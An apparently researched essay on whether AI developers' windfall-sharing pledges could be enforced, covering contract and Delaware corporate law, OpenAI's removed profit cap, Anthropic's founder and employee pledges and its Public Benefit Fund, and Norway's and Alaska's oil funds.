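The directors' defence was easier to make in 2020 than now, because it relied on a windfall being improbable. Discounted in the usual way, the expected cost of signing is about $1.1 billion if there is a 1% chance of a windfall 41 years away, but about $207 billion if there is a 10% chance of one ten years away. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing might breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent.

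A board in that position would do better to defend the payment as a proportion of profits. Under the illustrative formula, the payment doesn't reach 10% of pre-tax profit until profits pass 1.9% of GWP, and it doesn't reach 15% until they pass 3.8%. Even with hindsight, these proportions are close to those in the Occidental case, and the firm pays only out of money it has earned. So the defence would probably succeed for a profitable company whose directors are independent and can give good reasons for signing. It is weakest for a young company with no profits, because its investors paid for the windfall that the clause would give away. Such a company should ask its shareholders to approve the clause first.

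### Is the promise binding?

Courts don't normally enforce a promise to make a gift. The other side must give something in return, called consideration, but it need not be worth much. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, Bridge's series on the clause's legal prospects outside the United States, suggests that the distributor could provide it by paying $1 or agreeing to publicise the firm's promise.

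If the distributor gave nothing in return, O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on promissory estoppel, under which American courts enforce promises that others have reasonably relied on. They cite the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, which treats pledges to charity as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate has to pay the rest. California and New York still require evidence that somebody acted on the promise, which the work of setting up a distributor would supply.

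Estoppel is too uncertain to depend on for sums this large. The same rule allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires", and a judge facing a demand for hundreds of billions of dollars might well use that power. English law is stricter, since nobody there can sue on promissory estoppel alone. A firm can make a promised gift binding by signing a formal deed, but if it received nothing in return, the court will award only damages and won't order it to keep the promise.

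Publicity is also a risky form of consideration in Britain. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a later post in the series, Bridge warns that if AI firms loudly encouraged each other to sign, the competition authority could treat the clause as an anti-competitive arrangement, which would make it void. Bridge thinks this unlikely. But a firm about to earn a windfall might be happy to lose such a case, because it would pay a fine of at most 10% of one year's worldwide turnover and owe nothing more under the clause.

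### Can shareholders stop the payment?

If the windfall arrives, a shareholder could ask a Delaware court for an injunction forbidding the company to pay. The shareholder would have to prove that the payment is unlawful, show that it would cause irreparable harm, and persuade the court that an injunction would be fair to everyone it affects.

Losing money is not usually irreparable harm, since damages can make up for it. But Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of a director's duty as irreparable harm, so much of the argument in O'Keefe and colleagues depends on fairness. The distributor has a contract, and courts very rarely take contractual rights away from an innocent outsider. In a case about the merger of the energy companies El Paso and Kinder Morgan, the judge thought El Paso's shareholders would probably win at trial and would suffer irreparable harm. The judge still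 refused to rewrite the merger agreement, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms.

The distributor has to be innocent, though. During the takeover battle for Revlon, the court blocked an asset sale and a cancellation fee that the company had promised a friendly bidder. The court's reasoning suggests that it saw the bidder as a partner in shutting out a rival. If a founder had set up the distributor and staffed it with allies, shareholders could more easily portray it as an accomplice.

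Shareholders generally have three years from the signing of a contract to challenge it as a breach of duty. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986, and argued that the company committed a new wrong each time it carried out the contract. The court rejected this argument because any wrong had taken place when the company bound itself. By the same reasoning, shareholders would struggle after 2029 to challenge a windfall clause signed in 2026.

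The Tesla ruling also supports enforcing old agreements. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package* (2025), the court thought it inequitable to deny Musk payment for six years of work, partly because nobody could return the parties to their original positions. A distributor that had spent years preparing to give the money away could make a similar argument, although it would have given the company much less than Musk did.

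If a company wants to pay but its shareholders object, these rules protect the company. If the shareholders replace the board and the company then refuses to pay, the distributor has to sue.

### What could the distributor recover?

A distributor has a simple case if the firm reports windfall profits and then doesn't pay, because the firm's own accounts prove the profit and the formula sets the amount owed.

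Bridge is more worried about a firm that breaks the contract early, for example by selling its most promising AI before earning anything from it. The court would then have to value payments that might never come due. English judges award damages for losses that seemed "not unlikely" when the parties signed. They value a lost chance according to its probability, but award nothing if they consider it "remote speculation". The distributor would have to convince a judge that one company was about to earn more than 1% of the world's output, and that company would hold most of the evidence.

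The award would depend heavily on the judge's view of AI. In the example of a firm with $5 trillion in annual profits, the payments are worth about $5.4 trillion when they begin, discounted in the usual way. If the AI the firm sold had a 30% chance of producing that windfall immediately, the distributor has lost about $1.6 trillion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award about $54 billion, and one who thought the whole idea speculative would award nothing.

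In the comments on Bridge's first post, Will Greenman asked whether courts might value the loss as of the day of signing. If they did, the firm in the example could escape a bill of $488 billion a year by paying about $1.1 billion once, less than it owed for a single day. Greenman expected shareholders to force the firm to do this. Bridge replied that under *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, damages cover the losses that both parties had in mind when they made the contract. Since a windfall clause is entirely about an enormous future payment, both parties must have had that payment in mind. Greenman accepted this for a firm that had already recorded its profits, but doubted it would help against a firm that broke the contract before outsiders could see the windfall coming.

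Even full damages would be a weak deterrent, because they only make the firm pay what it already owed. Bridge describes the firm's choice as between certainly paying and possibly paying, with legal fees on top. If the bill is $488 billion and the lawsuit costs $1 billion, a firm that cares only about money should refuse to pay unless it is more than 99.8% sure of losing. Bridge acknowledges that this calculation leaves out the harm to the firm's reputation and its relations with staff and governments. The calculation also leaves out interest on the debt.

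A distributor would often prefer an order for specific performance, which makes the firm do what it promised. Courts seldom grant one for a promise to pay money, because damages are also money. English courts also refuse if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an honest third party, so a firm that had sold its AI to an unsuspecting buyer might owe only damages. Bridge therefore recommends a clause that promises a special class of shares. A court is more likely to order a firm to hand those over because the distributor can't buy them elsewhere.

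To deal with sceptical judges, the contract could send any dispute about the odds of a windfall to a panel of experts, whose decisions English courts rarely overturn. But the firm would push for sceptics on the panel, and would always know more about its own systems than the experts. Bridge also proposed a basis clause, in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect, so that the firm can't later dismiss it as speculation, but thought that an English court would probably strike the clause out as a penalty, meaning a punishment out of all proportion to the distributor's legitimate interests.

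A basis clause would also weaken the directors' best defence against shareholders, which is that a windfall is very unlikely. By signing the clause, they would be endorsing the opposite view.

English judges have traditionally read duties of good faith narrowly, whereas American law implies such a duty into contracts between businesses. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge advises drafters to state the clause's purpose at the start, ban specific manoeuvres, and require notice before the firm transfers its AI, so that the distributor has time to seek an injunction. Bridge also advises firms to choose another country's law if they can. That might not solve the damages problem, which Bridge expected to arise in other common-law countries too. But Bridge, a law student at the time, analysed remedies only under English law and shelved the project in 2023.

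### Ways around the clause

A signatory could try to record its profits in a parent, subsidiary or sister company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. A parent's accounts normally include every company in which it holds a majority, so this works well inside a corporate group. It works less well for a joint venture in which the signatory owns 49%, because at most 49% of the profit would count. If only a subsidiary signed, such as Google DeepMind without its parent Alphabet, the group could earn the money through another company.

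Paying the profits out as dividends first wouldn't reduce what the firm owes, because the formula counts profit before dividends. Delaware law also limits dividends to a company's surplus, which is what remains after accounting for its liabilities. This limit protects the distributor once the firm owes a specific sum, but it offers much less protection three years before a windfall, when the firm owes little or nothing and its most valuable asset may be an unfinished AI system.

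O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the firm would have no reason to try to escape the clause by selling that system to a company that hadn't signed. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion, of which shareholders would keep $1 trillion and the distributor would get the rest. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause takes its share of that as well, and shareholders would need a price of at least $3 trillion to still end up with $1 trillion. At that price, the distributor would still get its $2 trillion.

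The argument assumes that the buyer pays the firm and that the price reflects what the AI is worth. In an example Greenman put to Bridge, a well-informed shareholder believes that one business unit has a 30% chance of producing a windfall, which few others have noticed. The shareholder pushes the firm to sell the unit to an unbound company in exchange for that company's shares, and the firm passes those shares to its own shareholders. The shareholders still own part of the AI, but the firm that signed the clause doesn't. The distributor could sue for bad faith, or under the laws against moving assets out of a creditor's reach, but it would again have to prove what the unit was worth on the day of the sale.

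A firm could also owe less by splitting up, because the formula's rates rise with profit. At 2025 levels of world output, a company with profits of 5% of GWP would owe about $956 billion. If it split into five companies with the same shareholders, each earning 1% of GWP, they would owe about $53 billion in total, even if the clause still bound all five. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the profits of all successor companies to be combined. The terms that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest cover a signatory's affiliates, but a company that the signatory has handed to its shareholders may no longer count as an affiliate.

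Greenman also suggested that a firm might buy assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge thought this would be obvious bad faith, since shareholders are unlikely to own anything worth a noticeable fraction of world output. That argument works well for one huge purchase, but a court would find it harder to spot thousands of small ones.

Careful drafting can block each of these routes, but only after somebody has thought of it. O’Keefe and colleagues admit that others probably remain.

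### Outspending the distributor

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubted that anyone could draft a clause that would withstand the firm's lawyers. In a 2020 critique, which O'Keefe (2022) later published in *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*, Leike imagines a firm with profits of $11 trillion a year and argues that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. The drafters would have to write the clause long beforehand, on a budget of perhaps $10 million, so the firm could outspend them by a million to one.

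Leike could find no lawsuit that came close to this. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners over a leaflet, and the campaigners spent about £30,000, which is still a ratio below a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that they hadn't had a fair trial.

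The figure of $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative formula. With world output at its 2025 level, a firm that made $11 trillion would owe just under $2 trillion, and it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid one year's bill. Escaping the clause permanently would be worth several times as much. Legal spending also has diminishing returns, because once both sides have excellent lawyers and all the documents, another billion dollars is unlikely to change the result.

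O'Keefe replied that much depends on who is suing. Millions of individual beneficiaries would find it hard to organise, but a single distributor with a claim to the whole sum would have a strong reason to pursue it. The contract could make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and include standard terms from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is legally based. O'Keefe thought the best option would be to turn the right to payment into a security, a financial asset that its holder can sell.

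This is a convincing reply to the million-to-one ratio. A distributor with a good claim to $2 trillion could sell 1% of it for up to $20 billion and hire any lawyers it wanted. But the firm could also fund election campaigns or lobby for a law that cancelled the clause, and a single claimant would struggle to match that spending.

### When the firm is stronger than the courts

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a firm with windfall profits might bribe, threaten or manipulate judges, lawmakers and witnesses. How much their proposed remedies would help depends heavily on how dominant the firm had become.

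| Remedy | The firm leads its market but obeys courts | The firm can shape laws and outlast litigation | No court or government can reach the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement | Works wherever the firm has assets | Helps if the firm can't change the law there | Fails |
| Make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees | Works | Helps in court, but not against a new law | Fails |
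| Give the distributor shares in the firm | Works, and gives it a shareholder's right to sue | Helps for as long as the law protects shareholders | Fails |
| Give the distributor any AI that would help the firm in court | Helps to even the contest | Helps only if the distributor already has it | Fails |

If a firm can shape the law at home, the choice of court matters most. Its home legislature can't easily rewrite another country's contract law to please it, and a foreign court can seize whatever the firm owns in that country. A global company with customers and data centres abroad would have a lot to lose. The contract would also need to stop the firm from moving its legal home to a friendlier place. Sherman and Neely (2025) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* that the Court of Chancery's ruling against Musk helped to fuel a movement of companies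 out of Delaware.

A promise to share the firm's AI is of limited use because it too has to be enforced. A firm that refused to pay would presumably also refuse to hand over its best legal AI, so the distributor would need a working copy before any dispute began.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the clause would make the rule of law slightly safer by reducing the firm's power. The effect would be small, because a firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would keep about nine-tenths of them, and it would lose the rest only if it was already paying what it owed under the clause.

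## What has become of the pledges AI developers have made?

No AI developer has signed the windfall clause, but some have made other promises. OpenAI once promised a nonprofit all investor returns above a fixed limit, but has since replaced that promise with a different one. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge they remain legally free to withdraw.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

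OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit partnership in 2019 to raise money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit, which kept control of the partnership. As TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the plan, someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap applied.

Less is known about the limits for later investors. OpenAI negotiated them one by one, and Fortune (2019) reported only that they would differ from the first. OpenAI expected them to be lower. But *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, collects press reports that the cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would double it in under four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the increase.

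The cap did well on the first question of the four-part test because the nonprofit was a named party with a right to the excess. But the nonprofit also controlled the partnership that would owe the money, so the same board represented both the debtor and the creditor. To guard against this, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules stopped directors from profiting personally from a bad bargain, but a director with no stake could still want the company to raise more money, and investors disliked the cap.

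In October 2025 the partnership became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change removed the cap on returns, and investors now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. The Decoder put that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft ended up with roughly 27%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

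The cap on OpenAI investors' returns cost them next to nothing for six years, and it ended at about the point where it might have started to cost them something. If the first investors bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion, then, ignoring dilution, they would have reached the cap of 100 times their money once the company was worth $300 billion. OpenAI had passed that valuation by the time the cap was removed.

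### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old terms, the nonprofit stood last in line and then took everything. Let V be all the money the company ever pays to its owners, and C the total of all the capped returns. If V is more than C, the nonprofit's share was:

old share = V − C

Under the old terms, the Foundation would have received V − C if V exceeded C, and nothing otherwise. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26 × V in either case. The two amounts are equal when V is C ÷ 0.74.

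OpenAI has never published C. The example below assumes it was $1 trillion in 2025, based on $20 billion of investment and an average cap of 50 times that investment. It also assumes OpenAI sells no new shares, and it leaves out a further right to shares that the Foundation received. The third column applies the reported 20% annual increase for ten years, which raises C to $6.2 trillion.

| Total paid to owners | Nonprofit's share, fixed cap | Nonprofit's share, cap after ten years of 20% rises | Foundation's share at 26% |
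|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | Nothing | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $43.8 trillion | $13 trillion |

The Foundation therefore gets more than it would have under the old arrangement if OpenAI becomes one of the world's largest companies, but far less if OpenAI earns the much larger profits that the windfall clause was written for. The nonprofit would have received every dollar above the cap, and now receives 26 cents of each.

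Whether this was a fair swap depends partly on how likely the extreme outcome was, but more on whether the cap would have risen by 20% a year, as reported. With a fixed cap, and the same 15-year horizon and 10% annual discount rate as in the windfall clause examples, a chance of about 6% that OpenAI would pay out $10 trillion would have made the old claim worth $130 billion, the same as the new stake. Anyone who put the odds higher, as many people at OpenAI presumably did, should then think the nonprofit was short-changed. With the 20% rises, however, the total cap would have reached $15.4 trillion by then, and the old claim would have paid nothing even if OpenAI paid out $10 trillion.

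The harshest critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had lost most of what it owned. The best defence of removing the cap is that investors have no reason to fund a company's growth past the point where it hands over every further dollar. Altman said when the deal closed that OpenAI's need for capital made a stock-market listing the most likely path, and few people would buy listed shares with capped returns. This justifies better terms for new investors, but the existing ones had bought in knowing about the cap, and its removal gave them gains they had not paid for.

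The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later on set terms. It applies if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would value the company at about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. OpenAI promised "significant" additional equity in that case but did not publish the formula. The warrant is the part of the new arrangement most like a windfall clause, but Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI would honour it, given what happened to the cap. The Foundation would have to sue to enforce it, and at the time of the restructuring all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

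OpenAI may soon have to explain the warrant in more detail. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock-market listing, but had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In a public filing, OpenAI would probably need to tell investors how many shares the Foundation might one day claim.

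Judging by its published grants, the Foundation has spent only a small part of its wealth. At the restructuring it announced an initial $25 billion commitment, mainly for health and for protecting society against the risks of AI, with no deadline. In a first round of grants in December 2025, it gave 208 American nonprofits $40.5 million, about 0.03% of the value of its stake. Large foundations take time to hire staff and find projects, so a slow start proves little. But no outsider can require the Foundation to sell its shares and give away the proceeds.

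### The public's guardian

Usually nobody could list all of a charity's beneficiaries. If any of them could sue, the charity might spend its money on lawyers, so American law leaves enforcement of its obligations mainly to the state attorney general, an elected or appointed official who represents the public. The charity's directors can usually sue too, and courts sometimes allow suits by people with a special interest in the charity.

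The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, both oversaw OpenAI because it was incorporated in Delaware and based in California. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year, and OpenAI dropped that part of the plan after both attorneys general pressed it to. Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a law firm's summary, says Jennings checked that profit would not dilute the safety mission and that the nonprofit would keep control and be treated fairly in the deal.

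Both attorneys general then agreed not to object, with conditions attached. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI also promised to stay in California and to give the attorneys general notice of major changes.

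These are real concessions, and without the two attorneys general the nonprofit would probably have lost control altogether, but they mostly concern who governs OpenAI. The attorneys general also accepted the end of the profit cap and a 26% stake for the nonprofit, and the largest possible addition to that stake depends on an unpublished formula. Their decision not to object is weaker than a court judgment, since no judge tested whether 26% was a fair price and nobody but the attorneys general had a right to ask one to.

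The negotiation showed how much leverage a large company has even when it obeys the law. OpenAI executives had reportedly considered moving the company out of California while Bonta investigated, according to *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit In Control, State AG OKs It*. Moving would not have freed OpenAI from its existing duties as a charity, but an attorney general answers to voters, and a state doesn't want to lose one of its most valuable employers. An official would face much more of this pressure from a company worth $10 trillion than from OpenAI, which was worth $500 billion.

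### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, sued to enforce its original mission, claiming that Altman and OpenAI had taken donations for a charity and then abandoned its purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to halt the restructuring before trial. A jury later rejected Musk's claims (Grinstein 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*), and the restructuring stands.

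A donor has a stronger case than a stranger, since the donor gave something up and may have emails or agreements that record what the charity promised in return. Musk was a donor, and he could also afford a long case. His defeat therefore suggests that private lawsuits are a poor way to enforce a developer's promises to the public, although a verdict about one donor's dealings doesn't settle the matter for other charities. It also doesn't bind the attorneys general, who were not suing.

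Musk was an odd person to represent the public, since he owned a competing AI company, xAI. A rival may sue to slow down a competitor, which is one reason the law generally doesn't let private parties police charities. As a result, when the attorney general settles, usually no one else can challenge the settlement.

### Anthropic's three pools of money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Investors can sue listed companies over misleading statements, so Anthropic had to state the legal status of promises that until then had appeared mostly in essays and announcements.

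*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company, in its filing, calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not set dates or named recipients. The table below values each commitment at the $83 listing price. The employee figures are estimates, scaled down from TechCrunch's calculation at $95 a share.

| Commitment | Approximate value at $83 | Who could enforce it |
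|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Nobody outside the company, which owns the fund |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | The charity or donor-advised fund, once it has received the shares |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $46 billion | Probably employees who have met the terms of the written plan |
| Founders' pledge of 80% | $112 billion | Nobody |

The largest commitment, a pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares, is also the least binding. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that the founders held about 1.69 billion shares between them. The $80 billion figure, published in October, used an earlier private share price, and the same shares were worth $112 billion a month later. Most of the founders cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares for up to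 a year after the listing, so nobody will know until late 2027 whether they intend to start giving quickly.

Anthropic's founders would lose little power by keeping their pledge. They jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and each has a say in how to use it as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out that a founder could give away 98% of those shares and still help to run the company. This removes one common reason for founders to delay giving, the fear of losing control, but it also means that the pledge shares their wealth without sharing any influence.

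The employees' commitments are more secure. About half the staff take part in the donation programme. Under a plan filed with its registration papers, Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Once the shares reach a charity or a donor-advised fund, neither the employee nor Anthropic can take them back. A donor-advised fund is an account from which the donor recommends grants over time, but the charity that holds it legally owns the assets. These accounts have no minimum annual payout, so the money can sit in them for years. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) also reported that many employees can't transfer most of their shares until spring 2027.

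### The fund Anthropic owns

Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, which makes the fund look at first like the strongest of the company's commitments. Those shares were 5% of the company on 30 June 2026, but new shares issued around the listing have since diluted the stake to about 4.7%. Anthropic contributed them long before it would have owed anything under the illustrative windfall clause, since its revenue for the first half of 2026 was only $16.3 billion.

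The difficulty is that Anthropic in effect still owns the shares. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund that received them is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as grants to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, which may be useful if AI causes sudden job losses. But an attorney general who guards charitable property has no obvious claim to supervise a company's own subsidiary, and Anthropic's creditors could probably reach the fund if the company went bankrupt. The gift therefore fails the test that a gift to an independent foundation would have passed. By late November Anthropic had published no timetable for paying anything out.

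The fund is supposed to grow with the company. The board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, which Canelakes gives as the listing price, so the first increase could come at about $124.50 a share. This works much like a windfall function based on market value. Such a formula needs precise drafting, and this one leaves unclear whether each 50% step is measured from the original baseline or from the previous step. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold, from $1.5 trillion to $15 trillion, the company would pass 18 steps on the first reading and the fund could reach 41% of the shares. On the second reading it would pass only five and the fund could reach 15%, a difference worth $3.9 trillion.

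The ambiguity may never matter in practice, because every increase is at the board's discretion and the directors could add nothing without breaking a promise. A binding schedule would be worth much more to the public than a generous optional one.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can secure

Anthropic addresses such worries with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, of which the founders hold 50.1%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and that sitting trustees choose new ones. The trust has no right to profits.

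With a board majority, directors elected by the trust could add shares to the Public Benefit Fund, move the fund into an independent charity, or block an attempt to wind it up. No beneficiary can force the trustees to choose directors who would use these powers, and the directors could not make a founder hand over personal shares. Mowshowitz, in a close reading of Anthropic's listing documents, thought the trust looked better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The trust's members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity.

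Critics on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, have worried for years that stockholders could overrule the trust. Anthropic gave them some cause in 2023, when it disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, a power it presented as a failsafe for an experimental structure. Shortly before the listing, the forum user loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that nothing in the company's charter let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power must lie in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

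The listing documents partly answer the question. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a new class of shares that goes only to employees and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Outside investors such as Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights, so impatient investors alone probably can't remove the trust, and the criticism is weaker in that respect than it was. Insiders can remove it, and their personal fortunes depend on the share price. Half of them have pledged some of their shares to charity, which for now may protect the trust better than its legal terms do.

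Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but this gives the public no claim. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance profit with the public purpose, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A group of concerned people could easily buy $2 million of stock, but winning would be much harder. Experts told the Associated Press that directors have wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). A court would also be very unlikely to put a dollar value on "the long-term benefit of humanity".

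### The record of older pledges

In a 2004 letter to investors, Google's founders said they intended to give a foundation "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". The phrase "in some form" left the company considerable discretion. In 2005 it committed to giving away the value of 3 million shares, about 1% of its equity, over up to 20 years, and put $90 million into a new Google Foundation. It ran much of the rest through Google.org, which it made part of the company so that it could also invest in businesses and lobby. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own fund, though it has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying.

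Google kept the part of its promise that was easiest to measure. Its promise about profits is harder to check and matters more now. One per cent of Alphabet's after-tax profit for 2025 would be $1.3 billion, and no charity has a contractual right to it. Still, Google gave a good deal without any legal duty to do so, at a time when it was growing fast and wanted a good reputation.

For promises as large as the Anthropic founders' 80%, the nearest precedent is the non-binding Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found in 2025 that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise. Among the living who signed in 2010, it found that one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had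 done so. The figure for the dead is the fairer measure, because the living still have time. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but thought the urgency many people feel about AI might lead the industry's new donors to give sooner.

Progress has been slow partly because the fortunes grow faster than their owners can give them away. Someone with $10 billion who gives away $500 million a year while the rest earns 10% gets richer every year. AI founders may find it even harder to keep up. Anthropic's founders would need to give away more than $20 billion a year to dispose of $112 billion in five years, and any rise in the share price would raise that amount.

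The Founders Pledge avoids some of these problems because it is a binding contract, which entrepreneurs usually sign while their company is young. The sale of their shares determines when and how much they owe, and the charity can sue if they don't pay. The pledge's weakness is that a founder who never sells owes nothing, and one who borrows against the shares can live well without selling. Most start-ups also fail, so the total pledged is a poor guide to how much charities will eventually receive.

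The Anthropic founders could fix this by signing a contract with an independent charity to hand over their shares on set dates, whether or not they sell any. The contract could let them keep their special voting share, so they would lose no control. It would turn their $112 billion promise, which they can now revoke, into a debt the charity could collect.

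## Why have Norway's and Alaska's oil funds lasted?

Norway and Alaska collected money from oil companies while the oil was flowing and put it into state-owned funds, which have grown for decades. Developers who pledge their shares, by contrast, keep them until they choose to give. Supporters of an AI wealth fund often cite the two oil funds as proof that one could work. Both funds have survived many changes of government, but neither gives any citizen a legal right to money. In both places, the state owned the oil before anyone drilled for it, an advantage that no government has over AI companies.

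### Norway: from the seabed to the budget

Norway claimed the seabed off its coast in 1963, six years before Phillips Petroleum struck oil at Ekofisk, the first big field. Companies need a state licence to drill offshore. Much of the state's oil income comes from tax. Oil companies pay the ordinary corporate tax of 22% and a special petroleum tax of 71.8% on what remains, for a combined rate of 78% (22% + 71.8% × 78%). The state also owns stakes in many of the fields, so it pays its share of the costs and keeps its share of the revenue. It also collects dividends on its two-thirds stake in Equinor, the country's largest oil company.

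Companies accept a 78% tax partly because they can deduct what they spend. Suppose a field costs $100 million to develop and brings in $130 million, and the company deducts the cost at once. The deduction saves it $78 million in tax, so the field costs it $22 million after tax. It then keeps 22% of the revenue, or $28.6 million. Its return is 30%, the same as it would be with no tax. The actual rules are a little less generous, but the state behaves much like a partner with a 78% share of both costs and revenue.

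Norway must by law put the state's net income from oil into the Government Pension Fund Global. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund invests only abroad, so that oil money doesn't drive up wages, prices and the exchange rate at home. This also stops politicians from using the fund to rescue a shipyard in their own district. The fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner in mid-2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*, or about 4 million kroner per resident. In the first half of that year, it earned 1,753 billion kroner on its investments and received 89 billion in new money.

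Norway's government runs a deficit before counting oil revenue, and parliament covers it each year with a transfer from the fund. Since 2001 a guideline has limited these transfers, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. The parties first estimated this return at 4% of the fund's value and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. At the fund's present size, 3% is about 680 billion kroner a year. The money pays for public services, not direct payments to citizens.

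According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026), the fund belongs to the Norwegian people, "represented by the Government and the Storting", the national parliament. For an individual Norwegian, this ownership amounts to a vote. The fund is not a separate legal person, so nobody can sue it. Parliament could spend all of it by a simple majority, and the 3% limit is not set in statute.

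Norway's spending rule has held because the main parties agree on it and anyone can spot a breach by comparing the year's transfer with the value of the fund. Governments went over the limit after the financial crisis and again in the pandemic, then came back under it. The rule has also been easier to follow because 3% of a fast-growing fund has usually meant more to spend each year. Nobody knows how well the agreement would survive twenty years of poor returns.

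### Alaska: a lock on the principal

Alaska's state government owns the land under Prudhoe Bay, on the Arctic coast, and collects royalties from the companies that pump oil there. Legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million, as Jones and Marinescu recount in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to require that at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar payments go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. A later statute raised the share to 50% for newer leases. The requirement doesn't cover oil taxes.

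Alaska's fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Of this, $59.4 billion was principal, which the state may invest but not spend. Another $14.4 billion was unrealised gains on the principal, meaning increases in the value of investments the fund hasn't yet sold. When it sells them, the profit goes into a second account, the earnings reserve, which held the remaining $18.1 billion. Legislators can spend the reserve by a simple majority, so the constitution permanently protects only the principal, a little under two-thirds of the fund.

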